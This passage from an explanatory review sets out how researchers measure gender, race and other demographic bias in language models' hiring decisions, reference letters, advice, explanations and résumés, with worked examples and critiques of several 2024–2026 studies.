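An average gap can hide large differences between prompts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prejudice and Volatility*, divide a model's discrimination risk into a consistent part and an inconsistent part. They measure how likely a model is to use male or female words in different sentences about an occupation. With two groups and an unbiased target of 50% each, their definitions reduce to

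total risk = average of |P(a) − P(b)| across contexts

prejudice risk = |average of P(a) − P(b) across contexts|

volatility risk = total risk − prejudice risk

The same formulas apply when a model chooses between two equally qualified candidates, one from each group. Suppose an auditor tries two wordings of the prompt on three models.

| Model | Chance of choosing *a* / *b*, wording 1 | Chance of choosing *a* / *b*, wording 2 | Prejudice risk | Volatility risk |
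|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Variable | 70% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Erratic | 90% / 10% | 30% / 70% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All three models favour group *a* by an average of 20 percentage points. But the erratic model favours group *a* by 80 points with one wording and group *b* by 40 points with the other. Most employers would use only one wording, so they would never see the average.

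The variable model has no volatility risk even though its choices change with the wording. For two groups, volatility risk is positive only if the favoured group changes, so it isn't the same as variance. Yang (2025), in *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?*, uses the law of total variance instead, which splits risk into four parts. For a yes/no outcome D, a group G, a context C and a target rate t, this gives

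E[(D − t)²] = (E[D] − t)² + Var(E[D | G]) + E[Var(E[D | G, C] | G)] + E[Var(D | G, C)]

The terms on the right are *bias* (overall error), *disparity* (differences between groups), *sensitivity* (differences between contexts) and *uncertainty* (randomness in the model's output). With a target of 50%, each model in the table has a bias of 0 and a disparity of 0.01. Sensitivity is 0 for the steady model, 0.01 for the variable one and 0.09 for the erratic one. Uncertainty makes up the rest of each model's total of 0.25.

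Liu, Yang and colleagues tested 12 older models and found that nearly all of the risk was prejudice. Volatility made up 23% of the risk for ALBERT, a very small model, and less than 9% for each of the others. Most of the models leaned towards men for almost every occupation, so changing the sentence rarely reversed the lean.

In Llama 2, the chat versions had lower prejudice risk but higher volatility risk than the pretrained versions. Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that post-training corrects prejudice but leaves the model inconsistent. The increase could simply come from post-training shifting the model's preference by the same amount in every sentence. For example, if a pretrained model favours men by 50 points in one sentence and 70 in another, and post-training subtracts 60 from both, the model then favours women by 10 points in the first and men by 10 in the second. Volatility risk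 rises from 0 to 0.1, although the two sentences are still 20 points apart.

A model's rankings can be unstable even when its average position bias is small. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied models that score answers against written criteria. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average position bias, but its top-ranked answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts when the researchers balanced the order instead of keeping it fixed.

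An auditor can tell instability from a stereotype by repeating the test with many irrelevant changes of wording. A general stereotype should favour the same group nearly every time, while instability produces gaps in both directions. The auditor should keep the job fixed, because a stereotype that applies only to certain jobs could also produce gaps in both directions. Karvonen and Marks found that the gaps in realistic hiring prompts consistently favoured the same groups, so instability probably doesn't explain them.

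### Bias that develops through feedback

A model can also form a new bias while it works. In a hiring game, 15 models sorted equally able candidates from invented groups into different jobs, as Yildirim reported in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (July 2026). Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago adapted the game from a psychology experiment on people for their study, *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

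The model acts as a hiring consultant for 40 rounds. Each round has one job opening and four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs fall into four classes, with lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors as examples. After each choice, the model learns whether the hire succeeded, and it earns a point for every success. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model doesn't know this. Segregation can develop as follows:

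1. The first opening is for a lawyer. The model knows nothing about the groups and picks, say, the Tufa applicant.
2. The hire succeeds, as most hires do. The Tufa now have a perfect record in this class of job, and the other groups have no record.
3. A banker's job opens, which belongs to the same class. The model picks the Tufa applicant again, so it gains more evidence about the Tufa and none about the others.
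4. A Weki applicant succeeds as a janitor, and the model begins to fill similar jobs with Weki applicants. By the end, the groups work in different classes of job.

Failures are too rare to easily stop a model from repeating its choices. If each class comes up ten times, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. After five successes and one failure, the Tufa success rate is still 83%, which is better than an untried group's if the model's starting estimate is 50%. Repeating a choice also doesn't lower the average score, which is 36 points for any strategy, so a model can segregate the groups completely and still score as well as possible.

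Wu and colleagues measured segregation with a *stratification index*:

SI = 2 − average over groups of H(p)

Here p is a group's distribution across the four job classes, and H is its entropy in bits. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if every group works in only one class. Human players scored 0.84. Random choice scored 0.25 rather than 0, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. The leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than older and smaller ones from the same family.

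Results from modified versions of the game support the explanation. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, which made early successes rare, the models generally explored more and segregated less. Some still segregated heavily. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly, though only 0.31 when it reasoned first. The most effective remedy, which worked better than asking the models to be fair, was a bonus for variety equal to 1 / (1 + the number of earlier hires from that group in that class of job). It brought almost every model below the score for random choice. However, if groups differed in ability, the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires.

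If the models had already learned a stereotype, they should assign the same group to the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues found that the models' assignments varied between runs about as much as people's did, which suggests that the models learned these assignments during the game. They also tested five of the leading models, though not o3, on single job openings with no history. The stratification scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234, all below the 0.25 for random choice, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had no initial preferences.

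The 0.25 baseline is too high for the single-opening test, because it comes from 40 choices and each score in that test pools 400. If a model chose among the four groups at random with equal probability, 400 choices would give a score of about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 0.234, when it answered directly, and its assignments in the full game also varied least between runs. It may therefore have started with some associations between the invented names and the jobs. The prompt also lists the groups in a fixed order, so their order could influence the first choice, which feedback then reinforces.

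This mechanism would probably have less effect in real hiring. Wu and colleagues found in a similar game about resettling refugees that adding each person's age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70, and real résumés contain much more information. Employers also wait months to learn whether a hire succeeded. A system can't develop a bias this way if it assesses each applicant in a new conversation, with no record of past decisions and no further training on its results. If a system does keep a record, an auditor could replay the same sequence of openings and change only the first result from success to failure. If a different group then ends up with the lawyers' jobs, feedback is the cause.

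## How bias enters free text

In the hiring game, one early success could decide which group ended up with the lawyers' jobs. Early chance has a similar influence on a model's writing, because each word the model picks becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

P(letter | name) = P(w₁ | name) × P(w₂ | name, w₁) × … × P(w_T | name, w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

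A person's name can therefore affect the letter in two ways. It can directly change the probability of each token, and it can change earlier words, which then influence later ones. The second effect can't occur in a one-word decision because the model has written no earlier words.

An auditor has no correct letter to compare a generated one with, so they have to pick a feature of the text, such as its length or the number of words about leadership, and compare the average between groups. The groups may be equal on one feature and far apart on another.

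### How one word changes a reference letter

Researchers studying human-written recommendation letters distinguish "standout" praise, such as "brilliant", from "grindstone" praise, such as "reliable". Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* reports that academics with more standout praise in their letters are more likely to get a place at a top university, while grindstone praise lowers their chances.

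Suppose a model writes recommendation letters for Daniel and Emma, who have identical records. It starts with either "brilliant" or "reliable", choosing "brilliant" 52% of the time for Daniel and 47% of the time for Emma. It then adds four more phrases of praise. Because the model continues in the tone it has started, each phrase has an 80% chance of being standout praise after "brilliant" but only a 30% chance after "reliable".

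The table compares two versions of Emma's letter. In one, her name affects only the first adjective. In the other, it also lowers the chance of standout praise in each later phrase by 5 percentage points.

| | Daniel | Emma, first word affected | Emma, every phrase affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter opens with "brilliant" | 52% | 47% | 47% |
| Average number of standout phrases among the next four | 2.24 | 2.14 | 1.94 |
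| All four phrases are standout praise | 21.7% | 19.7% | 15.1% |

When bias affects only the first word, the average difference is a tenth of a phrase, which few audits would detect. But the difference is concentrated in a few letters. If the model used the same random draws for both people, 95 of 100 pairs of letters would be identical apart from the name. In the other five, Daniel would be "brilliant" and Emma "reliable", and his letters would average 3.2 further standout phrases while hers would average 1.2. An auditor should look at the most unequal pairs as well as the average.

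When the name affects every phrase, the average difference triples to 0.30 phrases. Daniel is then 1.4 times as likely as Emma to get a letter with only standout praise after the opening, even though the name changes the probability of each choice by at most 5 percentage points when the preceding text is the same.

### Temperature and the order of writing

These figures assume a temperature of 1. A lower temperature makes the more likely word even more likely, which can widen or remove a gap between two people. The table shows the difference between Daniel's and Emma's chances of being called "brilliant", in percentage points, for two pairs of starting probabilities.

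| Temperature | Starting at 52% and 47% | Starting at 62% and 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 12 |
| Close to 0 (greedy) | 100 | 0 |

In the first case, greedy decoding always gives Daniel the "brilliant" letter and Emma the "reliable" one. In the second, it always gives both the "brilliant" letter, so the difference disappears. An audit at one temperature may therefore be a poor guide to a product that uses another. However, sampling settings made little difference in Thaler and colleagues' study of occupations.

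Evidence from October 2026 shows that sampling also matters for a different kind of model. A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, often several at a time and out of order. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested three such models, LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, without changing their parameters between tests. They varied three settings:

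- how many tokens the model fills in at each step, on average (1, 2, 4 or 8)
- how it chooses which positions to fill first, for example those where it is most confident or a random selection
- how many positions it works on as one block (8, 32 or 128)

Filling in more tokens per step is faster, but the model predicts tokens in the same step independently of each other. In the reference letter, it could choose "brilliant" and a later phrase in the same step, so neither would influence the other.

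The four speeds, two orders and three block sizes give 24 combinations. For each, the models reasoned in writing about 10,000 questions from an open-ended version of the BBQ stereotype test, then gave an answer. In half of the questions, the passage didn't contain enough information to choose between two people. The bias score for these was

(stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers

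where "all answers" includes the correct answer, which is neither person. The score changed by more than 40% across the combinations for every model, and the settings also determined which of the three models looked most biased. Fine-tuning to reduce bias lowered the scores on average but left most of this variation in place.

Some of the variation may come from changes in accuracy rather than in stereotyping. Suppose a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite answers and 60 correct ones, for a score of 0.20. If a faster setting halves the correct answers and the errors still favour the stereotype three to one, the score rises to 0.35. Saito and colleagues also left out answers in the wrong format, and Dream produced many of these at high speeds, which makes its scores less reliable. Still, anyone using one of these models needs to test it with the settings they will use. The study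 measured which person the models named, so it doesn't show whether the same settings change the tone of a letter.

### Measuring bias in text

The simplest measures count words from a list, such as words of praise or doubt. They are easy to run and anyone can check them, but they ignore context. If "cannot" is on a list of negative words, "I cannot recommend her highly enough" would count as criticism.

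A *trained classifier* learns from labelled examples to recognise a quality such as positive sentiment. It can take context into account, but it may also respond to the mention of a group. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that sentiment models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than average. If a classifier scores two otherwise identical letters differently because one mentions the applicant's race, it adds a bias that the writer didn't have.

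Researchers can instead ask another language model to rate each text. This *model judge* can assess complex qualities, such as whether a letter would persuade an employer. However, it may share the writer's associations. A judge that also links nursing with warmth may not flag a letter that describes a female nurse as warm and a male nurse as skilled.

Researchers can use any of these measures in a matched-pair test. With free text, however, two letters usually differ even when the group has no effect. At a temperature of 1, a model can write two quite different letters for the same person. Even at a temperature close to 0, replacing one White man's name with another's can change an early word and everything after it. Researchers therefore need to know how much texts differ *within* a group before they can interpret a difference between groups.

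### Advice to different users

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) used word lists and matched pairs to audit career advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and from Llama 3.1 70B. Each of the 30 requests had eight versions, in which the user self-described as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any request, so an audit of refusals would have found no bias.

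To measure tentative language, the researchers counted 18 words and phrases, such as "might" and "perhaps":

hedging rate = 100 × (number of hedging words) / (total number of words)

The largest differences had small to medium effect sizes, measured by Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (0.73 against 0.40, d = 0.50, p = 0.012). Llama's advice to older immigrant women was less positive than its advice to younger immigrant men (0.55 against 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, d = 0.39, p = 0.047).

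The hedging gap is at most about half a word in a 150-word answer. It also seems to depend more on age than on gender. GPT-4's hedging averaged 0.68 across the four groups of younger users and 0.48 across the four groups of older ones, while the averages for men and women differed by only 0.07.

Some of these results are probably due to chance. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each model, for a total of 224 comparisons. About 11 of these would have p-values below 0.05 even if identity made no difference. The researchers did not correct for this, and they describe the results as exploratory. They also collected only one answer per request for each identity, so the study had little power to detect small effects.

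### Explanations of the same decision

Someone turned down for a job or a loan may need the explanation to challenge the decision or improve their next application. Unequal explanations can therefore be harmful even when the decisions are fair. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage study, for example, Mistral-7B gave the vague reason "Other" much more often for one neighbourhood than for another.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested explanations separately from decisions by stating the decision in the prompt and asking five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only to justify it. The audit used 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law, each in two versions that differed in the person's apparent group, which gave 400 pairs of explanations across the five models.

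All eight measures showed highly significant differences, with Cohen's d ranging from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level. The paper concludes that models explain decisions unequally to different groups, but these figures are poor evidence of group bias because they come from absolute differences, which are never negative. If one explanation is 20 words longer for a woman and another is 20 words longer for a man, the average absolute difference is 20 words, even though neither gender gets longer explanations overall.

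Random variation in wording can easily produce a "large" effect on this scale. If the signed differences follow a normal distribution around zero, so that there is no average bias, their absolute values have a mean of 0.80 standard deviations and a standard deviation of 0.60. This gives a Cohen's d of 1.32, which is higher than any of the eight overall figures in the audit. Repeating the test with two names from the same group would show how much of the difference is unrelated to demographics.

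The signed differences are more informative, and most are close to zero. Veldanda reports 25 of them, one for each combination of five measures and five kinds of comparison. Four are significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance.

| Comparison | Difference in length | Difference in number of distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +17.3 words* | +1.25* |
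| Racial minorities compared with White people | −2.2 words | +0.44 |
| Older people compared with younger people | −2.6 words | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | −14.2 words | −1.55* |

(An asterisk marks a significant difference.)

The fourth significant result, which is not in the table, is that explanations for Muslims had a reading level 0.58 grades higher than those for Christians. Women got longer explanations with more reasons, which doesn't seem to be a disadvantage. Muslims got fewer reasons, which is more worrying because it leaves them less to dispute, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. None of the differences in sentiment was significant.

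The average absolute difference in length also varied widely between models. It was 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This may be partly because its hidden reasoning used up some of the 512-token limit on each response, cutting some explanations short.

Telling Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length, sentiment, hedging or vocabulary. Veldanda suggests that pretraining may have built these inequalities into the models. Ordinary variation in wording would also persist under these instructions, since being fair doesn't require a model to use the same number of words each time.

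The instructions did reduce the disparity on one measure by 78% to 95%. For this measure, the model also had to justify the *opposite* decision, and the score was

1 − cosine similarity(explanation, explanation of the opposite decision)

where the similarity compares the two texts' embeddings. A low score means the explanation would hardly change if the decision did. But the disparity between groups could shrink because everyone's explanations became more specific or because everyone's became equally vague. The audit had no human ratings that could tell these apart.

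### Writing and screening résumés

Biased text can also affect a decision when one model writes a résumé and another screens it. *Automating inequality?*, published online in *PNAS* in November 2026, examined both the writing and the screening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned a gender in their prompts and had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model and occupation. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2.

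Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that the résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. Such duties rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier to guess whether each résumé was for a man or a woman. The classifier was right 81% of the time.

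The models must have supplied the gender differences here, because the people were invented and the prompts differed only in gender. In the Bias in Bios study, by contrast, some of the remaining clues to gender could have reflected real differences between men's and women's careers. The differences the models introduce need not be obvious to a reader, since small clues add up over a whole document. If each word in a 300-word résumé were on average 0.5% more likely for one gender, the combined odds would be about 4.5 to 1, roughly what a classifier needs for 81% accuracy. The accuracy therefore doesn't measure how large or harmful the differences are.

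The researchers had the models score the résumés. The average gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero, but the gap varied by occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of jobs, and about the same amount higher where they hold more than 80%. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the management researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré points out that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He recommends auditing each occupation separately.

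Carrasco Farré also thinks this cancellation explains why earlier studies disagreed, but it probably explains only part of the disagreement. Wang, Shen and Thaler averaged over many occupations too, yet all the instruction-tuned models they tested favoured women. In their test, no model had written a different résumé for each gender.

### Separating the two biases

A woman's résumé could score lower because the writer described her less favourably, or because the screener marks women down. To separate these causes, the researchers changed the stated gender on the same document. The models sometimes scored it differently, which must be bias in screening because the description of the candidate stayed the same. The wording of the résumés also affected scores.

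Four scores are enough to show the logic. The numbers here are invented.

| | Screener told "man" | Screener told "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| Résumé written for a woman | 79.0 | 77.8 |

The full gap is 80.0 − 77.8 = 2.2 points. Within a row, only the stated gender changes, which gives a screening bias of 1.2 points. Within a column, only the text changes, which gives a writing bias of 1.0 point. Hiding the applicant's gender from the screener would remove at most the screening bias, because the less favourable description would remain.

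The two parts add up to the full gap here because labeling the applicant a woman lowers the score by 1.2 points on either résumé. If the last score were 77.2 instead, the label would lower the score by 1.2 points on the man's résumé and 1.8 on the woman's. Because the label's effect would then depend on the wording, there would be no single correct way to divide the full gap of 2.8 points between them.

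The two biases also responded differently to changes in the prompts. When the researchers gave the models more detail about a candidate's education and experience, the differences in the text shrank, but the bias in scoring remained. A simple request for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. An instruction to favour women overcorrected, raising their scores by more than 20%.

The effects on scores are small, but they matter more near a cutoff. In a simulated selection, women in occupations that were less than 10% female were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models also recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. A Harvard and MIT analysis of 86,000 AI responses, described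 in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), also found that salary advice for the same candidate depended on gender.

The pay result changed somewhat when a name, rather than an explicit statement, signalled gender. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend higher pay for them. All the experiments were in English and based on the US labour market, and they did not follow real applicants. People who edit their own résumés may also remove wording that doesn't suit them.

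Even without a gender difference, automated writing can greatly affect screening. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three open models tailor real résumés to job postings, then ranked the candidates by how closely their résumés matched the posting. One rewrite replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained claims that the original résumé didn't support. With these claims corrected or removed, rewriting still displaced more than a third of the original top five. The study did not compare groups, but repeating it with the applicant's gender changed at random would show whether women and men lose their places equally often.

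## Whether bias in decisions and bias in text go together

If models that favoured men in hiring also wrote warmer letters for men, an auditor could test one kind of output and infer the other. Researchers have looked for links like this by measuring bias in two ways and calculating a correlation, which is 1 when the two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls as the other rises. They have made three different comparisons:

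- a model's word associations with its behaviour in a task
- the text a model writes with its multiple-choice answers or decisions
- a model's scores for candidates with who finally gets selected

Only the comparison of text with answers or decisions directly tests whether bias in one goes with bias in the other. Associations matter because they may cause bias in both, and selection matters because many employers pick the candidates at the top of a ranking rather than using a model's scores as decisions.

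### Word associations and behaviour in a task

The most common measure of association bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word *w*, it calculates

s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If "physician" has an average similarity of 0.5 to male words and 0.3 to female words, its score is 0.2. If "secretary" has similarities of 0.3 and 0.6, its score is −0.3. WEAT takes the difference between the average scores of two sets of words, such as stereotypically male and female jobs, and divides it by the standard deviation of the scores.

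Many researchers tried to reduce embeddings' bias scores, assuming that software built on the embeddings would become fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on older embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some training sentences or by moving words closer together or further apart. They then used the embeddings in systems that worked out whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech, and measured the systems' errors for different groups.

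A study of hundreds of trained models found a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most. It advised developers to measure bias in the application itself.

But the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that one WEAT word list tests whether an embedding links boys with maths and girls with the arts, while the pronoun task tests stereotypes about jobs. An embedding could easily have one stereotype without the other. When they repeated the experiment with association words taken from each task's own data, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of task bias but little or no correlation with others. The mismatch therefore explains part of the earlier result, but probably not all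 of it.

Using different data for the two measures can have a similar effect. In *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), models predicted people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. A measure of gender bias in the models' internal representations correlated with unfairness in their predictions when both measures used the biographies. When the internal measure used WinoBias sentences instead, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in unfairness (R² = 0.025).

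Even a single measure can change direction when the test data changes. Orgad and Belinkov calculated the gap in a classifier's precision between women and men in each occupation. Precision is the share of people labelled as, say, nurses who really are nurses. On the original test data, the gap favoured women more in occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.71. After they removed examples so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation was −0.89.

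This is because precision depends on how common the occupation is in each group. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of nurses and wrongly labels 2% of other people as nurses, regardless of gender. If 90 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses, its precision is 80% for women and 29% for men. If 50 in each group are nurses, its precision is 68% for both. With equal numbers of nurses, a classifier that mislabels women as nurses more often than it mislabels men would have lower precision for women, which can reverse the correlation.

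### The same measure before and after prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, avoided the mismatch by using the same measure on the same sentences. They gave four language models WinoBias sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. In one test, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two occupations as continuations of the text. In the other, the model answered a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they calculated

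selection bias = rate of choosing the occupation when the pronoun is male − rate when it is female

A model that chooses "carpenter" in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% of sentences with "she" has a selection bias of 50 percentage points for carpenters. The table shows the average size of this bias over 40 occupations, ignoring its direction, and the correlation between the two tests across occupations.

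| Model | Bias in continuations | Bias in multiple-choice answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 points | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 points | 9.9 points | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 points | 28.2 points | 0.97 |

(The fourth model, Mistral 7B, also had a correlation of 0.98, but the paper gives it exactly the same multiple-choice results as Llama 3 8B, which looks like a copying error.)

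These correlations show that the models associated the same occupations with men or women in both tests, but not that the bias stayed the same size. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell by more than half.

The high correlations also don't mean that an auditor could pick the fairest model by testing associations. Two invented models show why.

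| | Association bias, carpenter | Association bias, nurse | Task bias, carpenter | Task bias, nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +40 | −40 | +10 | −10 |
| Model 2 | +20 | −20 | +20 | −20 |

Within each model, the association test correctly predicts which occupation the model will link with men in the task. But Model 1 has the stronger associations and the weaker task bias. This is one reason Sivakumar and colleagues could find a strong relationship across occupations even if studies that compare whole models find none.

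Their result was less consistent for other groups. On BBQ questions, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but fell as low as 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The researchers do not claim that the associations cause the answers. The WinoBias tests are also nearly the same question in two formats, so they are good evidence that prompting leaves associations in place, but weaker evidence that associations predict a hiring decision or a reference letter.

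### Stories and multiple-choice answers

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares free text with multiple-choice answers more directly. It turns BBQ questions into story openings. In one, a man and a woman both leave graduate school. "One" plans to marry and adopt children, while "the other" has a new job opportunity with an uncle. The model continues the story, and GPT-4 then answers a question about who did what in it.

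Each opening has two versions, one that mentions the man first and one that mentions the woman first. The story can follow the stereotype, go against it or do neither. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in English.

| Results for the two versions | Share of pairs | Contribution to the bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Open in both | 11.7% | 0 |
| Stereotyped in one, opposite in the other | 45.6% | 0 |
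| Stereotyped in both | 22.5% | +1 |
| Stereotyped in one, open in the other | 7.2% | +½ |
| Opposite in both | 7.0% | −1 |
| Opposite in one, open in the other | 6.0% | −½ |

The neutrality score is 57.3%, the sum of the first two rows. The bias score is 0.161 (22.5% + 3.6% − 7.0% − 3.0%). A pair with one stereotyped story and one opposite story counts as neutral because the model assigned the roles by the order of the names, not by gender. But a strong order effect could hide a weaker gender preference, as in hiring comparisons.

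All ten models wrote stereotyped stories more often than stories that reversed the stereotype. Their bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and from 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean. Their neutrality scores ranged from 55% to 69% in English and from 49% to 61% in Korean.

Jin and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' answers to BBQ questions in which the passage doesn't say who did what. In a statistical model, the slope between the two bias scores was 0.015 in English (p = 0.832) and −0.102 in Korean (p = 0.048). A small slope doesn't by itself mean that the relationship is weak. The ordinary correlation between the models' average scores is 0.02 in English and −0.69 in Korean, so models with less biased Korean answers tended to write more biased Korean stories.

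### When a model answers "unknown"

The negative correlation in Korean may come largely from the option to answer "unknown", which is the correct answer to these questions. The BBQ bias score divides by the total number of answers, including "unknown", so a model that nearly always answers "unknown" scores close to zero, even if its answers would be biased without that option. A story often has to give its characters roles, so the same model has more opportunity to show bias in stories.

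Dividing the bias score by the share of answers that name a person gives the bias among those answers alone. The table lists this figure for five of the ten models in Korean.

| Model | "Unknown" answers | Bias, all answers | Bias, answers naming a person | Bias in stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 0.109 | 0.82 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.0% | 0.148 | 0.78 | 0.211 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.1% | 0.275 | 0.75 | 0.184 |
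| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.2% | 0.398 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.2% | 0.287 | 0.39 | 0.126 |

GPT-4o rarely named anyone, but when it did, it followed the stereotype about 91% of the time. GPT-3.5 named someone in most of its answers, and about 70% of those followed the stereotype. Across all ten models, counting only the answers that name someone changes the correlation between bias in answers and bias in stories from −0.69 to 0.87. In English, the correlation changes only from 0.02 to 0.25.

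The adjusted figures can rest on very few answers. In English, GPT-4o named a person in only 2.1% of its answers, or about 19 of 928 per run. A model that usually answers "unknown" may name a person only when the stereotype is especially strong, so its few remaining answers would exaggerate its general bias. More capable models may also write more stereotyped stories for an unrelated reason, such as filling in more details about the characters. The 0.87 is therefore not good evidence of a common cause, but it shows that the apparent conflict between stories and answers depends heavily on how one treats "unknown".

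Developers can train a model to decline questions about who is more likely to be a criminal or a good engineer, but an employer's hiring prompt may not let it decline. If the model has to shortlist someone or write an assessment, a low bias score that it got mostly by answering "unknown" is weak evidence of what it will do.

### Realistic writing tasks

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether short bias tests can identify the model that writes the least biased text. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, an older family of Google models. Two of the short tests measured the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is", and a third used WinoBias sentences. For comparison, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, each about a person in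 one of 40 occupations.

The researchers measured bias in three ways. *Skew* is the average lead of men over women across occupations. *Neutrality* is the average size of that lead, regardless of which gender is ahead. The *stereotype* score measures how often a person's gender matches the stereotype for the occupation. For example, a model that makes every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman has a skew of zero for those two jobs but the worst possible neutrality score, 1.

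In the Llama 2 family, the 13-billion-parameter model had the least bias on all three short tests. In text, it had the least bias in two of the nine combinations of measure and writing task, which were neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Picking one of the three models at random for each combination would identify the least biased one three times on average.

A result based on three models can't rule out a moderate relationship, and the nine comparisons are not independent. The text measures were also somewhat noisy because the researchers collected 30 texts per occupation from each Llama model. With that sample size, a model equally likely to write about a man or a woman in every occupation would still have an average neutrality score of about 0.14 by chance. The short tests read the probabilities directly, so they have no sampling error.

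But noise may not be the main reason for the mismatch, because the least biased model also differed across the three writing tasks. The bias in a model's bedtime stories poorly predicted the bias in its language exercises, even though both were about the same occupations and used the same measures. If text bias varies this much between two kinds of writing, no single test of decisions could predict it in both.

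### Evidence from models that read images

Two benchmarks from 2026 support different conclusions about vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) mostly asked the models to classify photographs, for example by answering "yes" or "no" to whether a person had wavy hair. When the models answered in their own words, the fairness results closely matched those from classification.

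This is evidence that the answer format doesn't greatly change the models' judgements. It is much weaker evidence about text bias, because the researchers used keywords to turn each written answer back into a label. If a model wrote "yes" for two people and described only one of them respectfully, both answers would get the same label. The researchers also couldn't assess the fairness of some models, which produced too few usable answers.

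In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked 69 questions about each, on hiring, law and healthcare. For the 38 multiple-choice questions, they measured the largest gap between groups in the rate of unfavourable answers, such as "suspect". For the 31 open questions, they used another language model to flag answers that showed bias based on appearance.

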